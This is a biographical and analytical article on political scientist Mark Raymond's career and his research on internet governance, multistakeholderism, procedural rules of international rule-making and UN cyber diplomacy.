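# Mark Raymond: career and work on the rules of internet, cyber and technology governance

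## Education, posts and collaborators

Mark Raymond is a political scientist at the University of Oklahoma who studies how states, companies and other actors make and change international rules, especially those for the internet and cyber security. In an interview with the Washington-based Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), he described his subject as "the politics of global rule-making". He worried that a judge, a company or a state legislature could settle an internet question for its own purposes and unintentionally harm users in another country. He also doubted that technology alone can fix such problems, because people with conflicting interests will find a way around a technical barrier.

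Raymond works in international relations (IR), the branch of political science that studies relations among states and other actors across borders. He belongs to its constructivist school, which holds that shared rules, ideas and identities shape what states want and do. Three other terms recur in his work. Global governance is the management of shared problems across borders without a world government. Procedural rules are rules for making, interpreting, applying and changing other rules, such as the requirement that states ratify a treaty before it binds them. A regime complex is a set of separate but overlapping institutions that govern one issue area, such as the several bodies that govern the internet.

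### From Toronto to Waterloo

Raymond's University of Oklahoma CV lists an honors degree in political science and international relations from the University of Western Ontario (2001), and a master's (2002) and a doctorate (2011) from the University of Toronto. In the summer of 2001 he interned at the Canadian embassy in Washington, where, according to his CircleID biography, he tracked the city's think tanks for the foreign ministry.

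The dissertation is titled *Social Change in World Politics: Secondary Rules and Institutional Politics*. The term "secondary rules" comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Primary rules require or forbid some conduct. A review of Raymond's later book, written for the ISSF, a forum for international security scholarship, gives the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons as an example. Secondary rules govern how people make and change primary rules. Raymond argued that world politics has secondary rules too. Raymond and Smith (2013) cited the dissertation two years later in *Reimagining the Internet* for the claim that actors make and apply global rules by drawing on established procedures, some of them unwritten, from international law and diplomacy.

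Raymond's conference papers show how his dissertation project became the 2019 book, *Social Practices of Rule-Making in World Politics*. He began with theory in two 2007 papers, one of them titled "Secondary Rules in World Politics", and then turned to historical cases. In November 2007 he presented a paper on how the powers that defeated Napoleon took joint charge of the peace between 1815 and 1822. He followed it with a paper on the interwar attempt to ban war in 2010 and one on al-Qaeda's attempt to change the international system in 2011. Each has a corresponding chapter in the book. Raymond used the term "institutional politics" in his titles through 2010 and "social practices of rule-making" from 2011.

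Raymond added the book's fourth case, on rules for what states may do in cyberspace, after the other three. In *Social Practices of Rule-Making in World Politics*, he thanks his Oklahoma department for the course releases and summer fellowships that helped him add it. By 2016 he was presenting a paper on international law in the cyber domain. The core of the theory is therefore older than his work on the internet. That counts somewhat in its favor, since he can't have built it to fit the internet disputes he later used it to explain.

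According to the acknowledgments, David Welch supervised Raymond's dissertation, Emanuel Adler and Steven Bernstein sat on the committee, and Richard Price was the external examiner.

Raymond moved to Waterloo, Ontario, while finishing his doctorate. He taught international law, international organizations and global governance at the University of Waterloo from 2009 to 2012, and became a fellow of the Balsillie School of International Affairs in September 2010. His vita gives July 2014 as the end of that fellowship, but the school's *Mark Raymond* page still lists him as a fellow.

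In his postdoctoral research there, Raymond asked how constructivism could be useful to a foreign ministry. In a draft conference paper, *Can Constructivism Improve Foreign Policy Practice in an Era of Global Governance?*, Raymond (2011) observed that older theories keep their hold on policymakers partly because they offer clear lessons. One lesson of realism, the school that puts power and security first, is that anarchy (the lack of any authority above states) never changes, so no government can sensibly try to change it. Raymond thought this gave foreign policy a conservative bias. Constructivists had criticized the theory behind such lessons without working out alternative lessons, which he set out to do in the paper.

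### The CIGI project

Raymond began to work on internet issues in August 2012, when he became a research fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo. His job, which he held until July 2014, was to develop CIGI's work on internet security and governance. According to a 2014 biography from Cyber Dialogue, he helped develop and carry out CIGI's internet governance project.

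CIGI launched that project, "Organized Chaos: Reimagining the Internet", in 2012 and had raised C$446,000 for it from donors and partners by July 2014. The project's premise was that Russia, China and the Arab states wanted more state control of the internet and had a plan for getting it. The industrial democracies preferred the existing multistakeholder arrangements, in which states, companies and civil society groups share governance, but in CIGI's view they had no coherent strategy for defending or improving them. CIGI's researchers hoped to supply one in time for the 2015 review of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference held in two stages in 2003 and 2005.

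Raymond's collaborator was Gordon Smith, a retired Canadian official who had been deputy minister of foreign affairs and ambassador to NATO and the European Union. Their July 2013 paper, *Reimagining the Internet*, was the first in the project's series. It starts from a diplomatic failure in December 2012, when the members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, met in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty. Eighty-nine states signed the new text, and 55 announced that they would not.

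Raymond and Smith read the quarrel as one about procedure as well as substance. They counted at least five sets of procedural rules in collision:

- Most of the rich democracies work from international law and diplomacy, which give states the authority to make rules and expect them to act in good faith.
- Russia and China prefer procedures that leave each state wide latitude and favor great powers over lesser ones, much as nineteenth-century practice did.
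- The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, insists on sovereign equality and fairness, a legacy of colonial rule.
- Companies are used to executive decisions, investor oversight and contracts.
- Engineers and hackers expect rough consensus, with influence going to whoever has the expertise.

In Dubai, such a collision made the negotiations collapse. The ITU customarily decides by consensus, but officials took what was supposedly an informal poll and then treated the result as a binding vote. After the collapse, two states that share either the 1988 or the 2012 treaty can continue under it, but a state bound only by the old text and a state bound only by the new one have no treaty between them. Raymond and Smith thought governments could cope with this. They worried more that the signatories might build a parallel institution for running the internet and so damage its ability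 to work as one network.

In the paper, Raymond and Smith also rejected a popular description of the internet as a commons. Economists define a commons as something that people cannot be kept from using and that each user depletes, like a fishery. Raymond and Smith answered that exclusion from the internet happens all the time. Governments block sites, and Egypt and Myanmar had temporarily shut down service altogether. Attackers knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Networks do get congested, but operators can lay more cable, route traffic better or charge by use. Raymond and Smith conceded that this answer to depletion holds only while someone keeps investing. They proposed thinking of the internet as a set of nested clubs. Every user belongs to the club of all users, the club of one provider's customers and the club of users in one country, and may join others, such as a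 newspaper's subscribers. Different clubs can therefore have different rules, and only some questions need a worldwide answer.

For those questions they recommended soft law, meaning voluntary codes and statements of good practice, ahead of treaties. Governments did not yet understand what a given rule would do, and a code is easier to amend than a treaty. Drafting a code also requires less prior agreement on procedure, which the parties lacked.

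The evidence may not support all of this. The paper only sketches the five traditions. It assigns one outlook to the Group of 77's 132 members while granting that they are culturally very diverse, and it infers the Russian and Chinese view from conduct. Raymond and Smith could not tell whether someone had manipulated the procedure for the Dubai vote or just handled it badly, and the two would call for different remedies. They were also taking sides, since they wanted a liberal democratic strategy to compete with the Russian and Chinese one. They did note that the democracies had greatly expanded their own surveillance, often over the protests of civil society groups.

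The paper series led to a book, *Organized Chaos: Reimagining the Internet* (2014). Raymond and Smith edited it and co-wrote the introduction, first chapter and conclusion. They had planned the series in two parts. One dealt with the immediate problems of technical standards, surveillance, intellectual property, and activist hackers such as the Anonymous movement. Contributors to the other were to engage with four scenarios for the internet in 2020. In the mildest, existing institutions changed gradually. In another, the internet split into separate but working blocs, perhaps a Western one and one for Russia, China and the Arab world. In a third, governments failed to agree and the network stopped working properly, which the editors thought relatively unlikely but too serious to ignore. In the last, hackers, criminals or terrorists destabilized large parts of the network.

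Raymond testified twice before the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, in Washington in December 2013 and in Geneva in May 2014. From 2014 to 2016 he belonged to the research advisory network of the Global Commission on Internet Governance.

### Oklahoma

Raymond joined the University of Oklahoma in 2014 as an assistant professor of international security and became an associate professor in 2020. He spent 2017–2018 as a Carnegie Fellow at Columbia University, and in 2017 he founded Oklahoma's Cyber Governance and Policy Center.

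Much of the center's work involved bringing outside speakers to Norman, the university's home town. Its first listed talks, in November 2017, were by Derrick Cogburn of American University, on who takes part in governing the information society, and Kenneth Rogerson of Duke, on social media and politics. In February 2018, Raymond also started a blog to bring academic research to a wider audience. A panel on election security that September included academics and people from the state election board and the Oklahoma branch of the American Civil Liberties Union. The University of Oklahoma's *The Cyber Governance Blog* reported in October 2019 that the center had become one of four university-based founding partners of the CyberPeace Institute, a non-governmental organization that works for stability in cyberspace. The others were at Indiana University, the Swiss federal institute of technology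 in Lausanne and the University of Paris 8.

The center also worked on the security of small local governments. In spring 2020, students examined the City of Norman's readiness for cyber attacks and recommended improvements. That fall, the center joined the university's water technology researchers to help the town of Purcell, Oklahoma, according to the college magazine article *Cyber Governance and Policy Center*. A new federal rule required every water system serving more than 3,000 people to assess its risks, including cyber attack, by June 2021. The partners hoped to turn the Purcell exercise into a tool that other towns could use. The project is a good example of the decentralization Raymond writes about, because a small town's water utility had to become a cyber security policymaker.

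In fall 2019, Raymond was a senior adviser to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress set up to review American cyber security strategy.

It is unclear which center Raymond directs today. The University of Oklahoma's *Mark Raymond* page calls him director of the Cyber Governance and Policy Center, and his vita from late 2025 gives that post no end date. But the center's own page, *Cyber Governance and Policy Center*, has the old name at the top and describes a Center for the Study of Emerging Technologies, whose wider remit includes AI, biotechnology and quantum technology. The page lists Raymond as co-director with Hunter Heyck, a historian of science and technology, but its contact details still list Raymond as director of the old center and as an assistant professor, a rank he left in 2020.

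It is unclear whether the new center replaced the old one. Heyck's biography on the new center's page includes a post held in 2023–24, so the new name was in use by then or soon after, but Raymond's vita and faculty page, both with entries from fall 2025, still use the old name. The university may have renamed the center without updating some of its pages, or both centers may exist. The date and terms of any change are not on record, so the safest description is that Raymond founded the first center and co-directs the second, and that the first may no longer operate separately.

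A second post is similarly in doubt. Raymond has been associate director for international security policy at the Oklahoma Aerospace and Defense Innovation Institute since spring 2023. The University of Oklahoma (2026) announced in August that it had restructured its defense research, and it did not list the institute among the cornerstone units, though the institute may still be open.

Raymond has been an associate editor of the journal *International Theory* since August 2023 and co-chair of the International Relations Theory section of the American Political Science Association since fall 2025. Both roles keep him involved in theory, the field where he started.

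### Collaborators

Raymond has co-authored most of his work on policy. He wrote about the South China Sea with Welch, his former supervisor. He and Justin Sherman, a cyber policy analyst, wrote about how authoritarian states use UN diplomacy to shape the rules of cyberspace, and he and André Barrinha wrote about cyber diplomacy as a subject for international relations. Jennifer Spindel has worked with him on great powers' use of technology regulation and on cyber threats to nuclear command systems. In 2025, he and Moritz Graefrath argued for letting some American allies acquire nuclear weapons. Typhaine Joffe has worked with him on cyber espionage and, with Katerina Tsetsura and others, on deepfakes. Several co-authors began as his students, including Stefanie Neumeier and Josie Smith, who also helped launch the Oklahoma center.

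Raymond's longest-running collaborator on internet research is Laura DeNardis, whose 2009 book *Protocol Politics* argued that the internet's technical standards are political. They presented a paper on multistakeholder governance in Bali in October 2013, while he was still at CIGI, and published a full-length article on the subject in *International Theory* in 2015.

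## Who governs the internet: the study with Laura DeNardis

Diplomats, companies and engineers often call internet governance "multistakeholder" but rarely explain what they mean. Raymond and DeNardis (2015) tried to define the term in *Multistakeholderism* and found that much of internet governance does not fit their definition.

Raymond and DeNardis modeled their work on a 1992 article on multilateralism by the political scientist John Ruggie. Robert Keohane had defined multilateralism as the practice of coordinating national policies among three or more states. Ruggie objected that this definition specifies the number of parties but not the relations between them. In his fuller definition, the states follow general principles that apply to a whole class of actions, whatever any one state's interests in a particular case. One example is a rule that every member must offer all the others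 the same tariff.

Raymond and DeNardis asked the same question about multistakeholderism that Ruggie had asked about multilateralism. Multilateralism has one class of actor (states) and one kind of relation among them (formal equality), but the arrangements people call multistakeholder vary on both counts. They therefore called the institution "inchoate" and began with a minimal definition. Multistakeholderism exists where two or more classes of actor jointly govern issues they regard as public, and where procedural rules spread authority among them. They called this spread of authority polyarchy.

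The definition excludes an association of firms, which has many independent decision-makers but only one class of actor. It also excludes a company's handling of its private affairs, because it covers only the governance of public issues. The participants, not the scholar, decide which issues are public.

Despite so much variation, Raymond and DeNardis thought it premature to dismiss the word as a buzzword. People keep building institutions in its name, and the two thought it worth explaining why such a vague label is useful to them. That is a fair reason to study the word, but it doesn't show that the word refers to a single institution.

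### Twenty-two forms

Raymond and DeNardis distinguished four classes of actor: states, intergovernmental organizations (IGOs) such as UN agencies, firms, and civil society. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two scholars of regulation, had left IGOs out of a similar scheme, partly because IGOs may hesitate to oppose their own member states. Raymond and DeNardis replied that the other classes also answer to someone, as firms do to shareholders and democracies to citizens. The four classes allow 11 combinations of two or more, made up of six pairs, four groups of three, and the full set.

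Raymond and DeNardis listed four kinds of authority relation. In a hierarchy, one actor may command and the others must obey. In a heterogeneous polyarchy, actors hold different formal powers, like the branches of a government. In a homogeneous polyarchy, they hold similar powers, like voters in an election. In anarchy, no authority relations exist.

Raymond and DeNardis ruled out hierarchy because an actor that only receives rules takes no part in governing. They ruled out anarchy because, in their view, rules can have authority as well as actors. IR scholars usually attribute authority only to actors, so they see none where no actor stands above the rest. Raymond and DeNardis argued that actors who govern something together must at least accept rules about what they are governing, who may take part and how to settle disputes. If those rules make everyone equal, the actors share authority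 equally, which is different from having none. That leaves two kinds of polyarchy, giving 11 × 2 = 22 forms.

Raymond and DeNardis tentatively extended this argument to the state system itself, though their typology does not depend on that extension. They suggested that because international law and diplomacy give states formally equal power to make rules, the system looks more like a homogeneous polyarchy than the anarchy described in IR textbooks. They also noted that for most of its history the system's main actors were empires, which did not treat their colonies as equals.

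The decision to exclude hierarchy had more immediate effects. *Thinking Clearly about Multistakeholder Internet Governance*, which DeNardis and Raymond (2013) presented in Bali, had included hierarchical arrangements in its definition of multistakeholder governance. That definition gave 33 forms and made the ITU a multistakeholder body. By 2015 they had changed the definition and the ITU no longer qualified, though their account of who could vote there was the same.

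### The five cases

| Institution | Work | Classes of actor | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) | Administers internet names and addresses | All four | Heterogeneous polyarchy |
| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Writes core technical standards | States, firms, civil society | Homogeneous polyarchy |
| ITU | Oversees telecommunications treaties and standards | All four | Mainly hierarchy, so not multistakeholder |
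| International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) | Sets standards for securities markets | States, IGOs, firms | Mainly heterogeneous polyarchy |
| UN Global Compact | Promotes responsible business | All four | Heterogeneous polyarchy |

ICANN shows how the classification works. It is a private non-profit corporation in California, formed in 1998 under contract with the US government, and it makes sure that no two users hold the same domain name or numerical address. It has a board, three supporting organizations that help choose the board, and four advisory committees, one of them for governments. Only the governments' committee can issue formal advice that the board must either adopt or justify refusing, in writing, to the committee.

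A proposed new ending for web addresses, such as .amazon, can set states against a global company. If the governments' committee formally advised against the ending, ICANN's board could still approve it, but would have to explain its decision to the governments in writing. Governments therefore have more authority than ICANN's other advisers, but they cannot give the board orders. Because formal powers differ among its actors, ICANN is a heterogeneous polyarchy.

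The IETF has no formal membership or votes. Anyone may join its mailing lists or attend its meetings, and participants decide by what they call "rough consensus and running code". Some engineers have more influence than others, but Raymond and DeNardis classed the body as homogeneous because that influence comes from expertise or reputation rather than from holding an office.

It is harder to see why the IETF counts as multistakeholder at all. Its participants act as individuals, and Raymond and DeNardis class individuals acting privately as civil society. Under the formal rules, the IETF therefore has only one class of actor and doesn't meet the definition. They included it because many participants work for technology companies, governments or universities. They therefore used the formal rules to judge authority but actual practice to judge who takes part. Judging both by practice might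 make the IETF seem less equal, since so many participants work for large companies.

At the ITU, firms and some other bodies can pay to become "sector members" and join its study groups. Only the 193 member states can change its constitution and treaties, and they must also approve some of the study groups' recommendations. The article lists non-governmental organizations (NGOs) among the bodies that can become sector members, but a few sentences later it says they can't. The 2013 draft said they were eligible. The main conclusion holds either way, because it depends on who can vote. But Raymond and DeNardis also cited the exclusion of NGOs as a difference between the ITU and many multistakeholder bodies, and that argument fails if NGOs can join.

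States also have more power than private bodies in IOSCO. Its ordinary members are mostly national regulators, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission, while stock exchanges join as affiliates with lesser rights. But a private self-regulatory body can become a full voting member if it is the main securities regulator in its jurisdiction. Such a body would outrank some state agencies, which the ITU's treaty-making rules do not allow.

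The Global Compact, which the UN launched in 2000, asks firms to adopt principles on matters such as human rights and corruption and to report on their progress. It has no means of enforcement, so Raymond and DeNardis called it governance only in a loose sense. They counted it at all because it can shape norms and expose firms to public pressure.

These classifications take some judgment. In the draft, IOSCO was a homogeneous polyarchy and the Global Compact did not include states. Raymond and DeNardis did not report a test of whether other researchers would classify the cases the same way. The four qualifying cases fill only three of the 22 forms, or five with some tentative additions. One addition, the Roundtable on Sustainable Biomaterials, gives equal weight in its main governing body to seven chambers of firms, civil society groups and public bodies. Raymond and DeNardis expected some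 forms to be rarer than others, but with so few cases, a form may lack an example only because nobody has looked for one.

### Forty-three tasks

People often ask whether the United States or the United Nations should control the internet. Raymond and DeNardis thought the question made little sense, because no single system runs it. They divided internet governance into six areas and 43 tasks, and named the main body responsible for each task:

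- Names and addresses, including the approval of new endings such as .wine.
- Technical standards for the internet and the web.
- Access and interconnection, such as the contracts that join one company's network to another's.
- Cyber security, from the design of encryption to the repair of faulty software.
- The policies of search engines, social networks and other intermediaries, for example on government requests to remove content.
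- The use of internet infrastructure to protect intellectual property, for example by cutting off users who infringe copyright.

Companies are the main actors for six of the seven tasks that involve intermediaries. Governments, acting directly or through laws and treaties, are the sole main actors for only five of all 43 tasks. When network operators connect by private contract, or a social network writes its own privacy terms, only one class of actor makes the decision. Raymond and DeNardis concluded that several crucial functions are "perhaps closer to industry self-regulation" than to multistakeholder governance.

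The "perhaps" is warranted because the list gives only the main body for each task, and others are often involved. It also counts fixing software flaws and overseeing the whole naming system as one task each. The list is good evidence that private companies do much of the governing, but it doesn't measure their share of the power.

Raymond and DeNardis were also skeptical about the UN's official definition of internet governance, which assigns roles to governments, the private sector and civil society. A 40-member working group wrote it in 2005. Most of the members were senior government officials, many from countries with repressive internet policies. The United States did not take part, and the bodies that set internet standards had no representatives. Raymond and DeNardis observed that defining multistakeholder governance was arguably not a multistakeholder effort. A commentary on CircleID,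 a website about internet infrastructure, defends the group on the grounds that it helped broker a compromise in which non-state bodies would lead on technical matters and governments on public policy. The group may have done so despite its unrepresentative membership.

### Procedure before substance

Raymond and Smith had described five traditions of rule-making that conflicted in Dubai. Raymond and DeNardis used the same five to explain why people disagree about multistakeholderism itself.

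The rich democracies of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) routinely consult stakeholders and have left more and more to industry. China and Russia hold what the article calls the Shanghai Cooperation Organization view, named after a regional body to which both belong. This view allows for little or no consultation, so they distrust the multistakeholder model. Many developing countries want a larger role for the ITU, where states vote as equals and their diplomats know the procedures. They often lack the experts to keep up with newer bodies. The IETF follows the engineers' approach, while ICANN's contracts with the registries that run address endings follow the corporate one.

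The five views overlap, and sorting them is a matter of interpretation. In *The Rising Geopolitics of Internet Governance*, DeNardis, Goldstein and Gross (2016) described only two visions, one of distributed governance and one of state sovereignty over cyberspace. Two are enough to describe the main diplomatic dispute, but having five makes it easier to see why a developing country might side with China on the ITU without sharing its politics, or why engineers and companies might disagree.

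Raymond and DeNardis advised the parties to agree on a working procedure before trying to settle substantive issues. Otherwise, they argued, talks are likely to break down over who may decide and how. But procedure affects who wins, so a government that expects to win a vote among states has a substantive reason to insist on one. Raymond and DeNardis recognized this kind of maneuver. They warned that governments can promote formal, top-down multistakeholderism to gain new powers, and that established companies can use the model to keep newcomers out. They did not explain what would lead such parties to agree on procedure first. Raymond and Smith's earlier preference for voluntary codes, which need less agreement of this kind, may be more practical.

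### Critics and later events

Internet governance scholar Milton Mueller considers "multistakeholder" vacuous and has called it "a longer and uglier word for pluralism", according to another CircleID commentary, which disputes his view. Raymond and DeNardis's definition partly answers this criticism, since it gives the term some content by excluding the ITU and private network contracts. But the 22 forms have little in common beyond a mix of actors and some sharing of authority.

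Another critique, *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, which cites the 2015 article, accepts the idea but argues that a yes-or-no label is too crude and lets processes that are not very open claim it. It proposes four largely independent criteria instead. Raymond and DeNardis's typology also goes beyond yes or no, but it sorts institutions by formal powers, and formal equality can hide practical barriers to participation. They acknowledged that taking part in the IETF requires technical knowledge, English, travel money and familiarity with its customs.

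The political objection to multistakeholderism is that it gives corporations too much power. Gleckman, in *Multistakeholderism*, called it a new way for corporations and their partners to try to govern the world. Progress in Political Economy reported that some activists speak of a "Great Takeover" in which elites replace intergovernmental cooperation. The list of 43 tasks complicates this objection. Bringing in governments and civil society would dilute companies' power where they already decide alone, but a multistakeholder body could give companies a new formal role where states decide. Readers can use the framework to identify which change is happening, but not to settle whether it is fair.

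Raymond and DeNardis did not treat multistakeholderism as good in itself. They thought some tasks suit companies, others suit states and others suit a mixture, but admitted that scholars might not yet have the tools to decide which arrangement suits which task. Four years later, the Global Challenges Foundation's *Multistakeholderism Filling the Global Governance Gap* (2019) still found too little research comparing cases across issues, and too little on accountability, legitimacy and who gains or loses.

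The word "inchoate" also suggests that the institution will mature, but it may not. Taggart and Abraham, in *Norm dynamics in a post-hegemonic world*, noted the norm's limited spread and questioned its future as the liberal international order weakens. Raymond and DeNardis found resistance in China, Russia and much of the developing world, which lends that doubt some support.

When the article appeared, the US Commerce Department still authorized changes to the master list of address endings, though in 2014 it had announced that it would hand over oversight to a "global multistakeholder community". When its contract with ICANN lapsed in October 2016, a task that one state had controlled passed to a body with several classes of actor. ICANN's constituent groups also gained formal powers over its board, including the power to remove directors. This fits Raymond and DeNardis's argument that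 an institution becomes more multistakeholder only when its procedural rules change.

The UN's review of internet governance in December 2025 changed less. The General Assembly made the Internet Governance Forum, a series of meetings held since 2006, permanent. Raymond and DeNardis had described the forum as a place to discuss policy, with limited influence over decisions, and making it permanent does not by itself give it the power to decide. States also made the final decision in the review, regardless of whom they consulted beforehand.

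### Clubs and connected devices

The case for breaking internet governance into parts resembles Raymond and Smith's earlier case against calling the internet a commons. Raymond developed the case against the commons label in *Puncturing the Myth of the Internet as a Commons* (2013). Economists call something a "club good" if many people can enjoy it at once but a provider can withhold it, as with satellite television. Raymond added that the internet becomes more valuable as more people join.

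Raymond thought that many writers who invoked the commons had mistaken some other problem for overuse. One complained in *The Atlantic* that online shops were living off traditional ones. Raymond replied that this was ordinary competition and did no damage to the internet. Others had political aims. A 2011 NATO report called cyberspace a commons while acknowledging that nobody could use it up, and Raymond concluded that its real purpose was to secure military access.

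If the internet is a set of clubs, the main danger is that one club's rules will harm outsiders. In 2008, for example, Pakistan tried to block YouTube at home and accidentally disrupted access to it around the world. Raymond proposed that every club accept a duty to "do no harm" to the wider network and to repair any damage quickly, and that decisions otherwise stay at the most local level that works.

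The club model does not fit every part of the internet. Raymond and DeNardis described names and numbers as a finite pool. Two users can't hold the same address, so in that respect an address is more like private property than a club good.

DeNardis and Raymond (2017) then turned to physical objects that connect to the network, in *The Internet of Things as a Global Policy Frontier*. Chander (2017), in *Future-Proofing Law*, used their work to show how hard it is to write a lasting legal definition of the internet. A US law on children's privacy defines it by the communication protocols in use and their predecessors or successors. Chander thought that even this might be inadequate, because DeNardis and Raymond had observed that connected objects challenge the usual description of the internet as "a shared universal address space". Such objects would also lengthen the 2015 list of tasks. A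 connected car, for instance, involves vehicle makers and road-safety regulators, which are not among the bodies Raymond and DeNardis had named.

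## How international rules change: the 2019 book and the research on cyber diplomacy

Constructivists have named many ways international rules change. For example, campaigners persuade governments to adopt a new rule, states argue about an old one until its meaning shifts, and regions adapt global rules to local custom. Scholars had explained much less well how anyone knows which of these to attempt, or when. The political scientist Miles Evers (2021), in *Review Essay 56*, recalled that when he asked a colleague how rules, norms, practices and habits relate to one another, the colleague laughed and answered, "nobody knows." In *Social Practices of Rule-Making in World Politics* (2019), Raymond tried to explain how people know which way of changing a rule to attempt, and when.

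His answer, which he had been developing since his dissertation, is that diplomats know what to do because they share procedural rules. Some are written, such as those in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lays down how states conclude, interpret and end treaties. Others are customary. Raymond calls making, interpreting and applying rules a social practice, meaning a pattern of action that other people recognize and can judge as done well or badly.

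A government that wants a new rule therefore has to propose it in an accepted way and defend it with accepted kinds of argument. Other governments judge the attempt partly on whether it does so. Raymond predicts that proposals following the agreed procedure will change the rules more often than those that don't. It follows that a weak state with skilled diplomats can gain more than its power would suggest, and that rule-making should achieve little where the parties disagree about procedure.

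### From a French offer to a ban on war

Of the book's four historical cases, the one on the interwar ban on war shows most clearly how the theory works. In April 1927, the French foreign minister, Aristide Briand, publicly suggested that France and the United States renounce war with each other. American officials suspected a trap. If the United States could never fight France, it would have to stay neutral whenever France fought somebody else, which came close to an alliance. In December, the US secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, countered by proposing that the two governments invite all the leading powers to sign a treaty renouncing war.

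Briand now had a problem, because France had promised to defend several allies and to support the League of Nations. But he could hardly object to other countries joining a renunciation of war that he had proposed himself. The governments dealt with the problem in 1928 by exchanging diplomatic notes in which they interpreted the treaty as leaving the right of self-defense intact. Fifteen states signed in Paris that August, and most other states joined later.

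Procedural rules that favored multilateral agreement turned a pact between two countries into a near-universal one. According to Evers, Raymond shows convincingly that neither the French nor the American diplomats had intended this result.

American self-interest explains part of the story. Kellogg wanted to avoid a pact with France alone, and widening the treaty let him do so. He also faced a large peace movement at home, which would have made a flat refusal politically damaging. Self-interest explains less well why he could use a wider treaty as a way out, or why Briand, who had wanted something else, went along. If governments regarded a general treaty as the proper way to make law about war, Briand had no respectable reason to refuse one. On this reading, procedure limited how the two governments could pursue their interests. The argument covers only how the rule was made, not whether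 states obeyed it, and Japan invaded Manchuria three years after signing the treaty.

### Vienna, al-Qaeda and the problem of proof

Raymond's earliest case is the great powers' joint management of Europe after the Napoleonic Wars. The peace treaty of May 1814 called for a congress of all the powers that had fought, but the four main victors meant to settle the important questions among themselves. France's chief negotiator, Talleyrand, made them follow the treaty. Evers considers this the best illustration of what procedural skill can achieve, because the victors had to give a defeated country equal status at Vienna and in later deliberations.

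But that winter the victors fell out over Poland and Saxony, and Austria and Britain wanted French support against Russia and Prussia. Talleyrand's argument gave them a legitimate reason to do what they already wanted to do. It is hard to say how much he would have achieved with it if the victors had stayed united.

Raymond's example of failed rule-making is the confrontation between al-Qaeda and the Bush administration after September 11, 2001. Both sides made arguments about the rules of world politics, but they shared no procedure for settling the dispute. Raymond contrasted this with the UN talks on cyber security, where states did agree on procedure. According to Evers's summary, he concluded that people can engage in rule-making without agreeing on procedure, but that it then has no effect. The comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion, because al-Qaeda was also a small armed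 group that had just killed thousands of people, and almost any theory would predict that governments would reject its demands.

Reviewers liked the book's ambition. Stephen Pampinella, reviewing it in *Perspectives on Politics*, credited Raymond with extending practice theory, the study of what diplomats and other actors routinely do, from particular fields such as diplomacy to argument in general. Practice theorists say that competent action rests on "background knowledge". Evers thought Raymond had made this vague idea usable by specifying that the knowledge consists of procedural rules, which a researcher can look up or infer from how people criticize one another.

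Evers also objected that the book has no theory of how procedural rules change. Raymond explains how these rules shape fights over other rules, but states fight over procedural rules too. All four cases come from the modern era, although Raymond says that procedure has changed a great deal since the age of city-states. Evers added that the book "under delivers" on its promise to show which procedural rules lead to which outcome, such as the adaptation or rejection of a norm.

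*Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics* (2025), by Bernstein, Glas and Laurence, offers a wider list of routes to change. One is "accidental incompetence", in which people alter a practice without meaning to and the new version lasts. Raymond's theory explains such cases less easily, since it ties success to performing the practice properly.

Evers calls the cases "hard" ones because most scholars of security expect material interests to outweigh procedure. Such cases help distinguish the theory from an explanation based on power or interest only if one can identify the proper procedure before knowing who won, because otherwise one could call any winner skilled. The Vienna case passes this test because the rule that Talleyrand used was already in the 1814 treaty. A better test would compare similar proposals that the same state made with more and with less procedural skill.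 Russia's long campaign to regulate cyberspace comes close to allowing this comparison.

### The UN expert groups

Russia began the UN debate in 1998 by seeking to regulate "information weapons". The United States and its allies did not want a treaty. Sukumar, Broeders and Kello (2024) explain in *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime* that the United States thought it was ahead in the field and wanted to keep its freedom of action. The allies also suspected that "information security", Russia's preferred term, meant control of speech. Years of Russian proposals produced only an informal forum to study the subject.

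That forum was the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), whose members were mostly diplomats. Six groups met between 2004 and 2021, and four agreed on a report. In the 2013 report, the experts recognized that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace. By 2015 the groups had also produced 11 voluntary cyber norms. One is that states should prevent attackers from using their territory against other countries.

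Raymond discussed these talks in the book's last case and in a 2021 article for the *Journal of Global Security Studies*, listed in his vita as "Social Practices of Rule-Making for International Law in the Cyber Domain". The 2013 agreement is surprising because the Dubai conference had collapsed the year before. Raymond argues in the book that agreement was possible because UN members, though they disagreed about the internet, agreed about how to make and interpret law. His chapter title, "Applying Old Rules to New Cases", describes the procedure. Lawyers and diplomats everywhere know how to argue about whether an existing rule covers a new situation, and they could do so without first deciding whether to write a treaty.

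The explanation fits his earlier work. He and DeNardis had described five views of procedure, two of which belonged to companies and engineers. Companies and engineers had little place in a small group of government experts, so agreement on procedure may have been easier there than in Dubai.

A simpler explanation is that governments gave up little by agreeing to the 2013 report. It left open how the law applies, so each government could sign it and keep its own interpretation. The fifth group failed to agree on a report in 2017, after Russia's interference in the 2016 US election. The procedure was much the same, so something else must explain the different result.

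Sukumar and colleagues nonetheless found signs that procedure mattered to the participants. Negotiators called the norms in earlier reports the "acquis", a settled body of agreement that nobody should reopen. Every GGE report since 2013 has put "norms, rules and principles" in a single section, which blurs the line between voluntary and binding commitments. When some states proposed opening with a separate section on existing law, China and Russia refused. Governments would be unlikely to fight over the structure of a non-binding report if they thought it made no difference. Sukumar and colleagues cite Raymond's 2021 article among research on how such habits produce shared understandings.

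### Authoritarian multilateralism

In 2018, the General Assembly created a sixth Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) and an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which had almost the same task but was open to any member state. In a December 2019 commentary for the *Washington Post*, which Almendron reprinted as *The U.N. passed a Russia-backed cybercrime resolution*, Raymond and Justin Sherman argued that the OEWG showed Russia and China had become better diplomats. The two governments had criticized the GGE as closed and unrepresentative, then built support for a forum where they could hope for a majority.

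Raymond and Sherman called this "authoritarian multilateralism". Drawing on Raymond's book, they argued that diplomacy depends on rules, and that officials from authoritarian states can master those rules too. They were responding to the many scholars who had assumed that multilateral diplomacy naturally favors liberal democracies, much as politicians once assumed that the internet did.

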